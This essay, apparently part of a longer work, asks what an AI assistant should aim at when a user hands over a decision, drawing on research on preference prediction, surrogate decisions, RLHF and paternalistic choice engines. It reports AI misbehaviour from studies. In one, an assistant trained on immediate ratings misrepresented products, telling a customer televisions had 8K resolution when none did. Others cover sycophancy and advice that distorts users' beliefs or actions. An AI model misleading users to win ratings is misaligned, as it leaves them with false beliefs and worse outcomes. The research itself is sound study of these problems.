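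Instructions still worked better for 28% of people, while choices worked better for 46%. People couldn't tell which group they were in. When they had to entrust their decisions to one of the two agents, and one was better, 56% chose the better agent, which is not significantly more than chance.

The researchers also fitted a noisy-choice model to each person's first 13 choices. It predicted 75% of the new ones, about the same as the AI agent. So a language model that reads a list of past choices can do roughly as well as the explicit calculation, at least with lotteries. Lotteries are a favourable case, because the new pairs closely resembled the old ones, whereas Dana has chosen few health plans. The analysis also left out the six people who most resemble a user who types "just pick". Their instructions were completely uninformative, and two of them had submitted nothing.

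An assistant with both kinds of evidence must choose which to follow when they conflict. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of such cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%, so the same user could get a different pick by changing models.

### Popular picks and narrow picks

An assistant that predicts each choice well can still make a poor series of picks. Suppose Dana watches thrillers on 60% of evenings and comedies on 40%, and the assistant can't tell which evening is which. It will be right most often if it picks a thriller every time, but then it never gives her a comedy. Picking at random in the same 60/40 proportions would give her both, but would be right on only 52% of evenings.

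*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of narrowing, and for a drift towards popular options, in two studies. The first used data from an app that ran between 2007 and 2012, covering about 110,000 real decisions by 1,000 American Facebook users to follow a page. For each user, the researchers drew 50 pairs of pages that the user already followed and asked GPT-4o which of the two to follow next. They compared a generic agent, which was given no information about the user, with a personalised agent, which was given the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line profile based on their status updates.

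Compared with a random pick from each pair, both agents slightly favoured popular pages, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. The personalised agent narrowed the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations against the generic agent's 0.21. It also chose pages whose followers had more similar personalities, whereas the generic agent slightly widened the range of personalities.

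A random pick is a weak baseline. Dana might well prefer the more popular of two pages she follows, and then the agent would be matching her preference. Since she followed both pages, the study also can't show an agent steering her towards things she doesn't like. About 16% of the pairs dropped out because an agent, usually the generic one, failed to name one of the two pages.

The second study used people's own choices as the baseline. Its 348 participants each picked 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, making 12,097 choices in all. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of items. Some had no information about the person, some had a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history, and some had the person's choices from the same list. The table gives the difference between each agent's picks and people's own, in standard deviations.

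| Agent | How unusual the picks were | Range of categories | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, all picks at once | −1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| With ChatGPT summary, all at once | +0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| With past choices, all at once | −0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| With past choices, one at a time | +0.3 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

The generic agent chose items that were far more popular than the ones people chose, as expected of an agent with only a prior. But agents with a ChatGPT summary made more unusual picks than people did. The summary may have exaggerated people's special interests. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT about beekeeping may still want to watch a popular film.

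An unusual pick doesn't necessarily reflect a person's taste. For most of the personalised agents, people with unusual taste were no more likely than others to receive unusual picks. The main exceptions were the agents that had seen the person's actual choices, especially when those agents made all their picks at once.

The narrowing was most severe for the agents in the bottom row, which added each item they picked to the person's list of past choices before picking the next. In Bayesian terms, they treated their own guesses as new evidence about the user. An assistant that records its picks as Dana's choices makes the same error, whether or not the picks change her tastes.

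These results also have limits. The agents with past choices had to avoid the items people had already taken, so they could pick only from what was left. All the agents ran on OpenAI models, and GPT-5-mini is a small one. Matz and colleagues measured how popular and varied the picks were, which doesn't establish whether people would have enjoyed them.

### How well people predict one another

An assistant can be a good stand-in for the user without being a perfect one, since human stand-ins aren't perfect either. The best evidence of this comes from medicine, where the stakes are much higher than in most decisions users hand to an assistant.

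*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* sets out the order of standards that doctors and relatives follow in end-of-life decisions. If the patient has written an advance directive, they follow it. If not, the relative acting as surrogate applies substituted judgement. When little is known about the patient's preferences, they fall back on the patient's best interests and choose the option with the best outcome. An assistant could adopt a similar order, and stop relying on inferred preferences when it has so little evidence of what the user prefers that its prior would determine the choice.

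*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a systematic review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

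Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were easier than average, the surrogates knew the patients personally but did no better than the rule. They were right in 78.4% of cases and the rule in 78.5%.

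One reason may be that people start from their own preferences when predicting someone else's. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants expected their partner to decide much as they would. People are also overconfident. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over, more than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81% depending on the question.

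Some surrogates don't try to predict what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites research in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

AI predictors now do at least as well as partners on one such question. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. All three of its models, including one that used only demographic data, predicted more accurately than partners did, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. That figure can't be compared directly with the 74% for lotteries because the questions were different.

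In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) want to go further and train a language model on what a patient has written. They had not yet formally tested a complete prototype, and they admit that such predictions are hard to check because the patient can't confirm them. Dana can confirm the assistant's prediction, which makes the assistant's job much easier to evaluate.

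Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the patient's messages reveal a relevant wish, the family should read them, and if they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and still sound like the patient. Marchegiani would rather have AI find and quote the patient's own statements, with their date and context. An assistant could do this for Dana in one line, by quoting her message from March that she would never leave her doctor. She could then see whether the pick is based on something she said or on what people like her tend to want.

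### Separating mistakes from preferences

If Dana has taken the plan with her doctor three years running, the noisy-choice formula gives an 87% chance that she is a keeper, and the assistant picks A. If the assistant instead assumes that she automatically renews whatever plan she has, a saver who had once landed in that plan would be just as likely as a keeper to renew it, so the renewals don't help distinguish the two. The estimate stays at 20%, and the assistant picks C. Her record is the same in both cases, but the assistant picks differently because it makes different assumptions about how she makes mistakes.

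Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that more data can't remove this problem. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Dana's renewals fit a careful shopper who loves plan A, someone who wants nothing in particular and renews mechanically, or someone who hates plan A and reliably chooses what she hates. Even knowing what she would do in every situation wouldn't show which explanation is right.

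Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the third one, even though it looks contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. It takes very little extra code to reverse both what a person wants and how she pursues it, and the reversed version predicts exactly the same behaviour. Some absurd explanations, such as that Dana wants whatever she does, need an even shorter program than a realistic account of ordinary wants and biases. The argument is partly informal, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, but choosing an odd language just to get the right answer would be an assumption too.

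People constantly distinguish each other's mistakes from their preferences, and they often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some "normative assumptions", which a machine would also need. For example, most of us would give more weight to a choice that Dana made after comparing the plans than to an automatic renewal. An assistant can use that rule without solving the general problem. The noisy-choice formula doesn't include that rule. It allows for random slips, but it treats a mistake that someone repeats every year as a preference.

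People agree less when the assumption matters. They would disagree, for example, about whether paying $800 a year to keep a doctor is sentimental or wise. If the assistant corrects Dana's record for sentimentality, it relies on a view about what is good for her, which this target was supposed to make unnecessary.

The assistant could instead forecast what Dana would have chosen, without trying to find out what she really wants. This avoids much of the philosophical difficulty, but it copies any inattention in her past choices. The forecast also becomes less reliable when her circumstances change. If the insurer withdraws her old plan and she has to start afresh, a keeper will look for her doctor's name, while an inattentive saver may not.

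### When there is no preference to find

The formulas assume that Dana puts a value on each plan before anyone asks. Psychologists have doubted such assumptions for decades. In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people chose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other. If the answer depends on how someone asks the question, people may be working out their preferences on the spot.

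Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, apply this idea to shopping agents. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. All 25 needed examples or an explanation of at least one feature before they could state a preference. Examples enabled them to do so in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples, and explanations in 75% of the cases where they had asked for explanations.

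Their benchmark, CoShop, simulates such users. In its clothing version, a user has preferences about 37 features on average but starts out aware of only about four. She becomes aware of others when the agent asks about them, shows her examples or explains them, depending on the feature. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent does some research and recommends five items, and she chooses one. The agent succeeds if she chooses the target item.

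Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94% when it received all of the user's preferences at the start, but only 28% when it had to learn them by talking to CoShop's users. The best score in these conversations in any of the three product areas was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothing. Newer models may do better, but none of the five tested volunteered explanations of technical features, so users never formed preferences about them. The same failure would matter in choosing a health plan, which has many such features.

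Giving two of the models the user's past ratings did not improve their scores, although two past choices were very useful in the lottery experiment. The difference may be that a lottery has only prizes and probabilities, whereas CoShop's agents had to find one item among tens of thousands. Dana has only three plans to choose from, so her problem looks more like the lotteries. But her past purchases can't reflect a preference about deductibles if she has never understood them.

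CoShop doesn't test the strongest form of the objection, because each simulated user has a target item from the beginning. The target is the last item a real person bought or rated highly, and all the simulated user's preferences follow from it. She therefore discovers preferences she already has rather than forming new ones. *AcCoRD* (2026), another benchmark with simulated shoppers, includes niche preferences that a user is unlikely to think of unprompted, but it too builds the preferences around a product chosen in advance. Neither benchmark covers the possibility that two equally fair explanations would leave Dana wanting different plans.

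Some tastes seem fairly stable. In the second study by Matz and colleagues, participants saw the films, books and podcasts in random order, in order of general appeal or in an order based on their own profile. The order made no significant difference to how varied their choices were and little difference to how unusual they were. These are group averages, so the order may still have changed which titles individuals chose, but people browsing films don't appear to take whatever comes first.

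A user's preferences can also have gaps. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone who is forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational, because she may choose differently on different days. The noisy-choice formula would treat her as nearly indifferent, but being indifferent is different from being unable to compare. If Dana were indifferent between A and C, $20 off the price of A would settle the matter. The discount won't help if she has no idea how to weigh her doctor against $800, because she won't know how to weigh her doctor against $780 either.

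An assistant can handle gaps like these by using only the preferences that Dana does have. She may have no view on deductibles but firmly want to avoid a bill she can't pay, and the assistant can rule out any plan that exposes her to one. If two plans remain that differ only in ways she has never thought about, any estimate of which she would have chosen will come almost entirely from the prior. The assistant then has to explain the difference to her or choose by some other standard.

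## Aiming at the user's reported satisfaction

An assistant that aims at reported satisfaction picks the plan it expects Dana to rate highest, whether or not she would have chosen it herself.

Aiming at reported satisfaction avoids some of the trouble with inferred preferences. The assistant doesn't have to separate Dana's mistakes from her wishes in a record of old renewals, because she says how satisfied she is with the plan itself. She can do this even if she had no preference beforehand. A traveller who couldn't predict whether she would enjoy a week of temples can say whether she did once she is home. Like inferred preferences, reported satisfaction requires no theory of what makes a life go well.

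Ratings are also quick to collect. A company can gather thousands in a day and use them to compare two versions of an assistant, but it would need years to find out how its users' lives went.

### How ratings become a reward

Ratings influence an assistant's picks mainly through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. The company then fits a second model, called a preference model or reward model, which gives every response a score. A common formula links the scores to people's judgements:

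P(people prefer response 1 to response 2) = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is the noisy-choice formula again, with the scores r₁ and r₂ in place of dollar values and β set to 1. If response 1 scores 1.1 points higher, people should prefer it about 75% of the time. The company adjusts the scores until they fit the judgements it collected and then trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly.

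An assistant can earn a higher score by finding Dana a better plan or by making the same plan sound better. If people prefer answers that mention plan B's free gym membership and leave out its premium, training will make such answers more common, although nobody asked for them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a comparison in which several language models, when giving advice, flattered or agreed with the user more than people did.

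Companies now train assistants on a lot besides human feedback, such as synthetic examples based on written specifications. But Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback is still central, and that most of it captures short-term preferences.

### Three measurements of satisfaction

An assistant could ask Dana to rate the pick when she first sees it or after she has lived with it. It could also ask whether she regrets the pick once she knows how the alternatives would have turned out. The table lists her same-day ratings along with invented ratings for the later dates.

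| When Dana gives her rating | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the pick | 7 | 9 | 6 | B |
| After a year with the plan | 8 | 6 | 7 | A |
| After a year, knowing what the other plans would have cost | 7 | 4 | 8 | C |

Dana gives plan B a 9 because of its extras. A year later, having paid twelve premiums and used the gym twice, she lowers her rating to 6. When she learns that plan C would have cost her $1,400 less, she lowers it to 4. If she had been on plan A, she would have kept her doctor and given it the highest rating after a year. An assistant that aims at reported satisfaction could therefore pick any of the three plans, depending on when it asks her and what she knows by then.

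Only the same-day rating arrives quickly, so companies have a practical reason to rely on it. The assistant would have to predict the later ratings from what similar users reported, since Dana will have only one plan this year.

Asking her on the day how she would feel about missing a cheaper plan wouldn't help much. Psychologists have long modelled the pleasure of an outcome as depending partly on what might have happened instead (reviewed in Mellers, 2000, *Choice and the Relative Pleasure of Consequences*), but people seem to underestimate this effect. In the two experiments of *Feelings Not Forgone*, people turned down a gamble and then learned how it would have ended. Those who would have won felt worse than they had predicted, and those who would have lost felt better. Their predictions were the same whether they or a computer had turned the gamble down.

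### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

Evidence from real users also suggests that immediate ratings can be high when advice is bad. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had a language model read the conversations. After a first screening, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation, from "none" to "severe", on its potential for three kinds of distortion:

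- Reality distortion leaves the user with false beliefs, for example because the assistant has confirmed a theory that her colleagues are spying on her.
- Value judgement distortion replaces the user's values with the assistant's, for example when she asks whether her partner is "toxic" and accepts the verdict.
- Action distortion leads the user to act against her own values, for example by sending a break-up message that the assistant wrote.

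The table combines Anthropic's summary of the rates of severe potential with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, collected between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Share of thumbs-up when potential was moderate or severe | Share of thumbs-up when there were signs of actual distortion |
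|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Of the three, potential for action distortion is closest to a handover, because it arises when users leave value-laden decisions to the assistant. Choosing a user's lunch wouldn't count, since the researchers classed help with low-stakes tasks as "none". Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with less than 1% in software development. Users usually asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and accepted the answers with little resistance. Sharma and colleagues regard deferring to an assistant as harmful if it leaves people with false beliefs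 or leads them to judge or act against their values, but not in itself.

The low ratings in the last column are weaker evidence than they appear. The classifier often identified actual distortion from expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my intuition", and a user who writes that is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The favourable ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, are more informative. These users presumably rated their conversations well because they hadn't found out that the beliefs were false. Dana's rating of plan B could similarly stay high for years if nobody told her about plan C.

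The ratings also don't prove that users like being misled. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may differ from those who don't, and people probably click more often when a conversation is unusually good or bad.

A classifier run on transcripts misses most of what matters in a handover, because it is applied to one conversation at a time and usually has no information about what the user values or does next. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the assistant. But many conversations with high potential may have done no harm, since a user who sends a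 message she didn't write may still agree with all of it. If Dana accepts plan B with "perfect, thanks", the transcript will look the same whether or not the plan suits her.

The classifier was also imprecise. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can mean a rating of "moderate" instead of "severe".

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model also favours such answers, as users appear to. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, and drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Picking the answers that a standard preference model scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering answers. The company had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may explain why its scores didn't lean towards disempowering ones as raw ratings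 do.

### Rating the outcome instead of the conversation

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how immediate ratings affect an assistant that helps people choose. They trained small language models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the price and eight features of each of three products, though some features may be unspecified. The customer has to ask the assistant for this information, then buys one product or nothing.

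The researchers scored each decision by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

A larger language model played the customers and rated the assistants. When it rated them right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell, eventually below zero in the shopping task. One assistant trained this way told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

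Liang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways of valuing an interaction. In a simplified form of their definitions:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, U(s) is how well the user would do in it, and the sum runs over all states. b(s) is how strongly the user believes s is true, and P(s) is the probability of s under a model of the world that the assistant's advice doesn't affect. An immediate rating reflects the foresight value, so the assistant can raise the rating just by changing what the user believes.

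Suppose plan B would be worth $600 a year more to Dana than plan C if it covered a specialist she needs, and $1,400 less if it didn't. The chance that it covers the specialist is 30%, so B's hindsight value compared with C is 0.30 × $600 − 0.70 × $1,400 = −$800. If a cheerful description convinces her that the chance is 90%, B's foresight value is 0.90 × $600 − 0.10 × $1,400 = +$400. She then rates plan B highly, although the description hasn't changed the plan.

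The remedy is to ask for the rating later. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones just to train an assistant would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the rater learns the result before giving a rating. The assistant can still influence what the customer buys, but not how the purchase turns out. The simulation may contain errors, but the assistant can't exploit them by misleading the customer.

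The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people recruited online. Participants received a requirement, questioned the assistant and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately, and buyers rated it again after learning whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
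|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. Participants' immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility for the assistant trained on immediate ratings, but they did for the other assistant. An immediate rating can therefore be informative if the assistant is honest.

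This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can train an assistant to mislead. But the models were small and are now old, and a language model generated the ratings used in training. The participants were also shopping to meet a requirement someone had given them, with no money at stake.

A handover would be harder to simulate than a request for an 8K television, because Dana hasn't named a requirement that can be checked. A simulation of her year with plan B would have to assume how much she cares about her doctor, the premium and the hours on the phone, and any error in those assumptions would affect the rating. The assistant would again depend on inferred preferences, at least in training.

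Participants in the human study also learned nothing about the products they had passed over, so they could be disappointed with what they had bought but couldn't regret missing a better offer. In the training simulations, the gap between ratings and true utility shrank further when the rater had full rather than partial information about the outcome.

### How satisfaction depends on who chose

Even a well-informed rating reflects more than the quality of the option, because people can feel differently about the same outcome depending on who chose it. Botti and Iyengar (2004), in *The Psychological Pleasure and Pain of Choosing*, compared people who chose for themselves with people who had the choice made for them. Choosers were more satisfied when the options were attractive but less satisfied when the options were unattractive. Participants had expected to be better off choosing in both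 cases. The differences emerged even before people experienced the outcome, so a same-day rating would already include them.

Responsibility is the likely explanation, since someone who picks a hotel can take some of the credit if it is good and has herself to blame if it is bad. *When Choosing Is Not Deciding* (Botti and McGill, 2006) found that people who chose for themselves were more satisfied with good outcomes and less satisfied with bad ones than people whose option was chosen for them, but only when the options were easy to tell apart.

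A low rating may reflect the fact that the assistant made the choice, not the quality of the option. Suppose Dana would give a hotel 9 out of 10 if she had found it herself, but gives it 8 because the assistant picked it. An assistant that takes the 8 as a judgement of the hotel will underrate the hotel. It will overrate a bad hotel if Dana gives it 4 instead of the 3 she would have given it had she chosen it herself. The gap between the good and the bad hotel shrinks from six points to four, so it would be harder to tell good options from bad ones using ratings of the assistant's picks than using ratings of people's own choices. A company that compared the two kinds of ratings would also overrate its assistant where every option is unpleasant and underrate it where every option is pleasant.

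Choosing for oneself may add only a little satisfaction when the choice is a health plan. In *Choice freedom*, Botti, Iyengar and McGill (2022) review research in which choosing for oneself raised satisfaction when the choice was about pleasure but not when it was about getting something useful. Even with pleasures, the effect doesn't always appear. In the first of two experiments in *Choosing from an Optimal Number of Options*, Onuma and Sakai (2019) found no significant differences in how good people thought a curry tasted.

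The emotional burden of choosing may be greatest when the stakes are highest. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, analysed interviews with 19 parents whose babies had died after a decision to limit life support. In the United States the parents had made that decision themselves, while in France doctors had made it. Hospitals in the two countries also differed in other ways, such as how much emotional support they gave, so the researchers ran three laboratory studies in which students imagined being such parents. People felt worse when they had made the decision themselves, but they also resented giving it up. A user who hands over a painful choice could therefore feel both relieved and resentful, which a single satisfaction rating can't show.

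In most of these experiments, the people who didn't choose had a choice imposed on them, whereas Dana asked the assistant to pick. Botti, Iyengar and McGill suggest that people can keep a sense of control if they freely hand a choice to someone who acts in their interest. If so, Dana might rate the assistant's pick almost as she would rate her own choice. But she might also blame herself for trusting the assistant.

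### What only the user can report

The best argument for this target relies on later ratings from a user who knows what the alternatives were, since same-day ratings are poor. These later ratings can reflect information that no outside observer has. The insurer knows what Dana paid and how often she called, but only she knows how much the calls annoyed her or whether the deductible kept her from seeing a doctor about a sore knee. Once she has lived with the plan and seen what the others cost, she can weigh all of this together.

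Even these reports are ambiguous, because people adapt. Suppose patients at plan B's clinic wait six weeks for an appointment. Dana is furious in January, but by December she books early and rates the plan 7. Perhaps the waits no longer bother her, or perhaps she has stopped expecting anything better. The assistant could tell her that plan A's clinic sees patients within a week and ask again. If her rating drops to 4, she had just stopped expecting anything better. If it stays at 7, the waits probably don't matter much to her, although people also tend to defend what they already have.

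Dana knows plan B from experience but plan A only from a description, which weakens this comparison. She would be judging A much as she judged B on the day she gave it a 9. Costs are easier to compare, because the assistant can work out what each plan would have charged for the care she received.

Luck also affects what she reports. Suppose plan C costs $2,400 in a healthy year and $10,400 in a bad one, and one year in ten is bad. Its expected cost is 0.90 × $2,400 + 0.10 × $10,400 = $3,200, as in the original table. Nine users in ten will be glad they had plan C, and one will be horrified. Averaging over many users only partly solves this, because a ten-point scale limits how much a disaster can lower the average. If the nine lucky users rate plan C 8 and the unlucky one rates it 1, it averages 7.3, higher than a plan everyone rates 7. An assistant that maximises average ratings would pick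 plan C even if most users would pay to avoid the risk.

Telling users about the alternatives can also change how they feel about what they have. In a doctoral thesis, Gu studied "choice closure", the sense that a decision is finished. In four studies, cues that suggested closure made people more satisfied with bad outcomes and less satisfied with good ones, apparently because they stopped comparing them with the other options. Reopening the comparison should do the reverse, which would make ratings more informative but also make users with a bad pick less happy. Dana can't act on learning of a bad pick until the next enrolment period, so the timing of a check matters.

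How much an assistant should trust Dana's report depends on what she is reporting. She knows best how worried or irritated she is, but her bills are a better source on cost. Suppose she has seen that plan B costs $1,400 more than plan C and still says she is happy with it because she likes the gym, though she has visited it only twice. An assistant that aims at reported satisfaction has to accept her answer and renew plan B. It would need a standard that doesn't depend on what she says to call the renewal a mistake.

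## Aiming at the user's long-run interests

An assistant that aims at Dana's long-run interests could conclude that renewing plan B was a mistake even while she says she is happy with it. To do so, it needs a standard for what makes a life go well.

Philosophers usually sort these standards into three families. Hedonists hold that Dana's life goes well as far as she enjoys it, so worry about a high deductible counts against plan C. Desire theorists hold that it goes well as far as she gets what she wants, or what she would want if she knew the facts, so keeping her doctor counts if she cares about that. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health and friendship, are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them. An assistant using such a list might pick whichever plan is most likely to get her sore knee examined.

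Enjoyment and informed desire are fairly close to the other two targets. Dana's rating after a year is evidence of how the plan made her feel, and her inferred preferences come close to informed desires once the assistant corrects them for mistakes. But an assistant that follows an objective list of what is good for her can override everything she says and does.

On any of these standards, the assistant has to consider more than expected cost. Plan C costs $3,200 a year on average, but $10,400 in a bad year. Suppose plan A, which averages $4,000, costs $3,800 in a healthy year and $5,800 in a bad one. Suppose also that Dana could find at most $6,000 in any year. She could always pay for A, but C would leave her $4,400 in debt one year in ten. An assistant might therefore pick A to serve her long-run interests, even though C is cheaper on average.

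### Someone has to set the starting point

In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), Thaler and Sunstein make the best-known argument for steering people towards what is good for them. They imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever food comes first. Some food has to come first. The director could arrange the food at random, or try to give customers what they would choose on their own, but those choices depend on the arrangement. Arranging the food for the customers' benefit looks better than either, as long as they can still take anything they like.

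Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure "better off" as objectively as possible. Their later phrase "as judged by themselves" makes the proposal much less demanding. An objective standard could put the salad first for a customer who would still rather have cake after thinking it over.

An assistant that must pick a health plan resembles the director, but it has better authority to influence the choice because Dana asked it to pick, while nobody asked the director to influence lunch. Dana therefore has little reason to complain that the assistant interfered.

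But the cafeteria argument shows only that the assistant has to pick something, not that it has to pick according to its own view of Dana's good. The cafeteria director can't rely on what customers would choose anyway, because they may have no preference apart from how the food is arranged, but an assistant often can rely on what the user would choose. If Dana has chosen the plan that includes her doctor in several past years, after comparing offers that insurers presented in different ways, her preference doesn't depend on the presentation.

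Dana's invitation also has limits. If you ask a friend to order for you in a restaurant, she may avoid the dish that made you ill last time. But you would be annoyed if she ordered you a salad because she thinks you should lose weight, since you only asked her to choose a meal. Dana has similarly authorised a choice among three plans. Letting the assistant choose strengthens the case for steering her towards goals she already has, but it doesn't permit the assistant to give her new ones.

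### Correcting means and replacing ends

The restaurant example depends on the difference between means and ends. An assistant corrects Dana's means if it helps her get what she wants, and replaces her ends if it decides what she should want. The difference is clear in some cases but not in others.

| Dana's reason | What the assistant does if it overrules her |
|---|---|
| She takes B because she thinks it covers her doctor, and it doesn't | Corrects her means |
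| She takes C because she compared premiums and overlooked the deductible | Corrects her means |
| She takes B because she expects to use the gym every week | Corrects her means, if its forecast of her behaviour is better than hers |
| She takes the plan with the lowest bill this month and ignores later bills | Unclear |
| She takes A because she thinks loyalty to a good doctor is worth $800 a year | Replaces her ends |

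The main mistake Sunstein hopes to correct is neglect of the future. *Brave New World* cites research by Gillingham and colleagues, which found that car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as if it were worth only 16 to 39 cents. Suppose a more efficient car costs $800 extra and saves $1,500 in fuel, after the usual discount for money that arrives later. These buyers would value the saving at $240 to $585, so they would refuse the car and lose $700.

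Sunstein concedes that calling this a mistake requires a philosophical assumption. Someone might see her self in ten years as a different person and care little about that person's bills. Sunstein assumes that she remains the same person and should give weight to her whole life. Most people would agree, but this is an assumption about ends, so even the most familiar correction in behavioural economics includes a small judgement about how to live.

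Aiming at the user's long-run interests differs little from aiming at their inferred preferences when the assistant corrects only how they pursue their goals. The assistant would still ask what Dana's doctor is worth to her and use that value in its calculation, while accounting better for her errors. The two targets differ more when the assistant overrules the value she places on her doctor.

### Choice engines

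Sunstein wants AI to do much of this correcting. A person gives a "choice engine" some information about herself and her preferences, and it returns one or more recommendations. A laptop buyer might ask for a price under $1,200, a weight under three pounds and at least eight hours of battery life. An engine for car buyers could also add up running costs over several years, and the car it marks as best might be one the buyer would never have considered.

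Sunstein argued in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) that choice engines could save people money and time and protect their health and safety. Among older policies, legal mandates treat everyone alike, and labels help only those who pay attention to them. A choice engine has the advantage that it can give each person different advice and leave them free to ignore it.

Sunstein distinguishes choice engines with no paternalism from those with mild, moderate or high paternalism. The table applies this scale to an engine that judges plan C to be best for Dana. Sunstein doesn't spell out the mild level, so that row uses the recommendations and defaults that he elsewhere counts as paternalistic when they respond to a person's biases.

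| Degree of paternalism | What the engine does | Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| None | Offers a menu | It lists all three plans with their costs |
| Mild | Recommends an option or makes it the default | It marks C as best for her, or enrols her in C unless she objects |
| Moderate | Puts obstacles in front of other options | It asks whether she is sure about B and requires several more clicks |
| High | Forbids other options or makes them extremely hard to get | It refuses to enrol her in B |

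A user who says "just pick" invites the mild level, because a pick is at least a recommendation, but not the others. If Dana overrides the pick and asks for B, one reminder about the $1,400 could help her, but repeatedly asking "are you sure?" would punish her for disagreeing.

An engine could help with retirement saving even if it knew only a modest amount about each worker. Sunstein suggests that employers enrol each worker in the plan most likely to improve that worker's well-being, and let workers opt out. The best plan for a cautious 50-year-old with two children and a salary of $150,000 may be hard to identify, but an employer can at least rule out many bad ones. An assistant could also start by ruling out bad options. If one health plan covered the same care as another and cost more in every kind of year, the assistant could discard it without knowing anything about Dana's values.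 It couldn't discard Plan B this way, because Plan B includes a gym, which Dana might value.

Sunstein also warns that an engine might know only a user's age and income, and give crude advice that ignores her tastes. AI might share human biases or have new ones, and an engine's designers might want the user's money more than her welfare. As a test, Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. It supplied ten techniques, such as quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price, along with some remarks about ethics. Sunstein wants legal safeguards, possibly including restrictions on hidden fees and on options that are clearly worse than others on offer. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) later gave a stronger warning that AI that works against people's freedom already exists.

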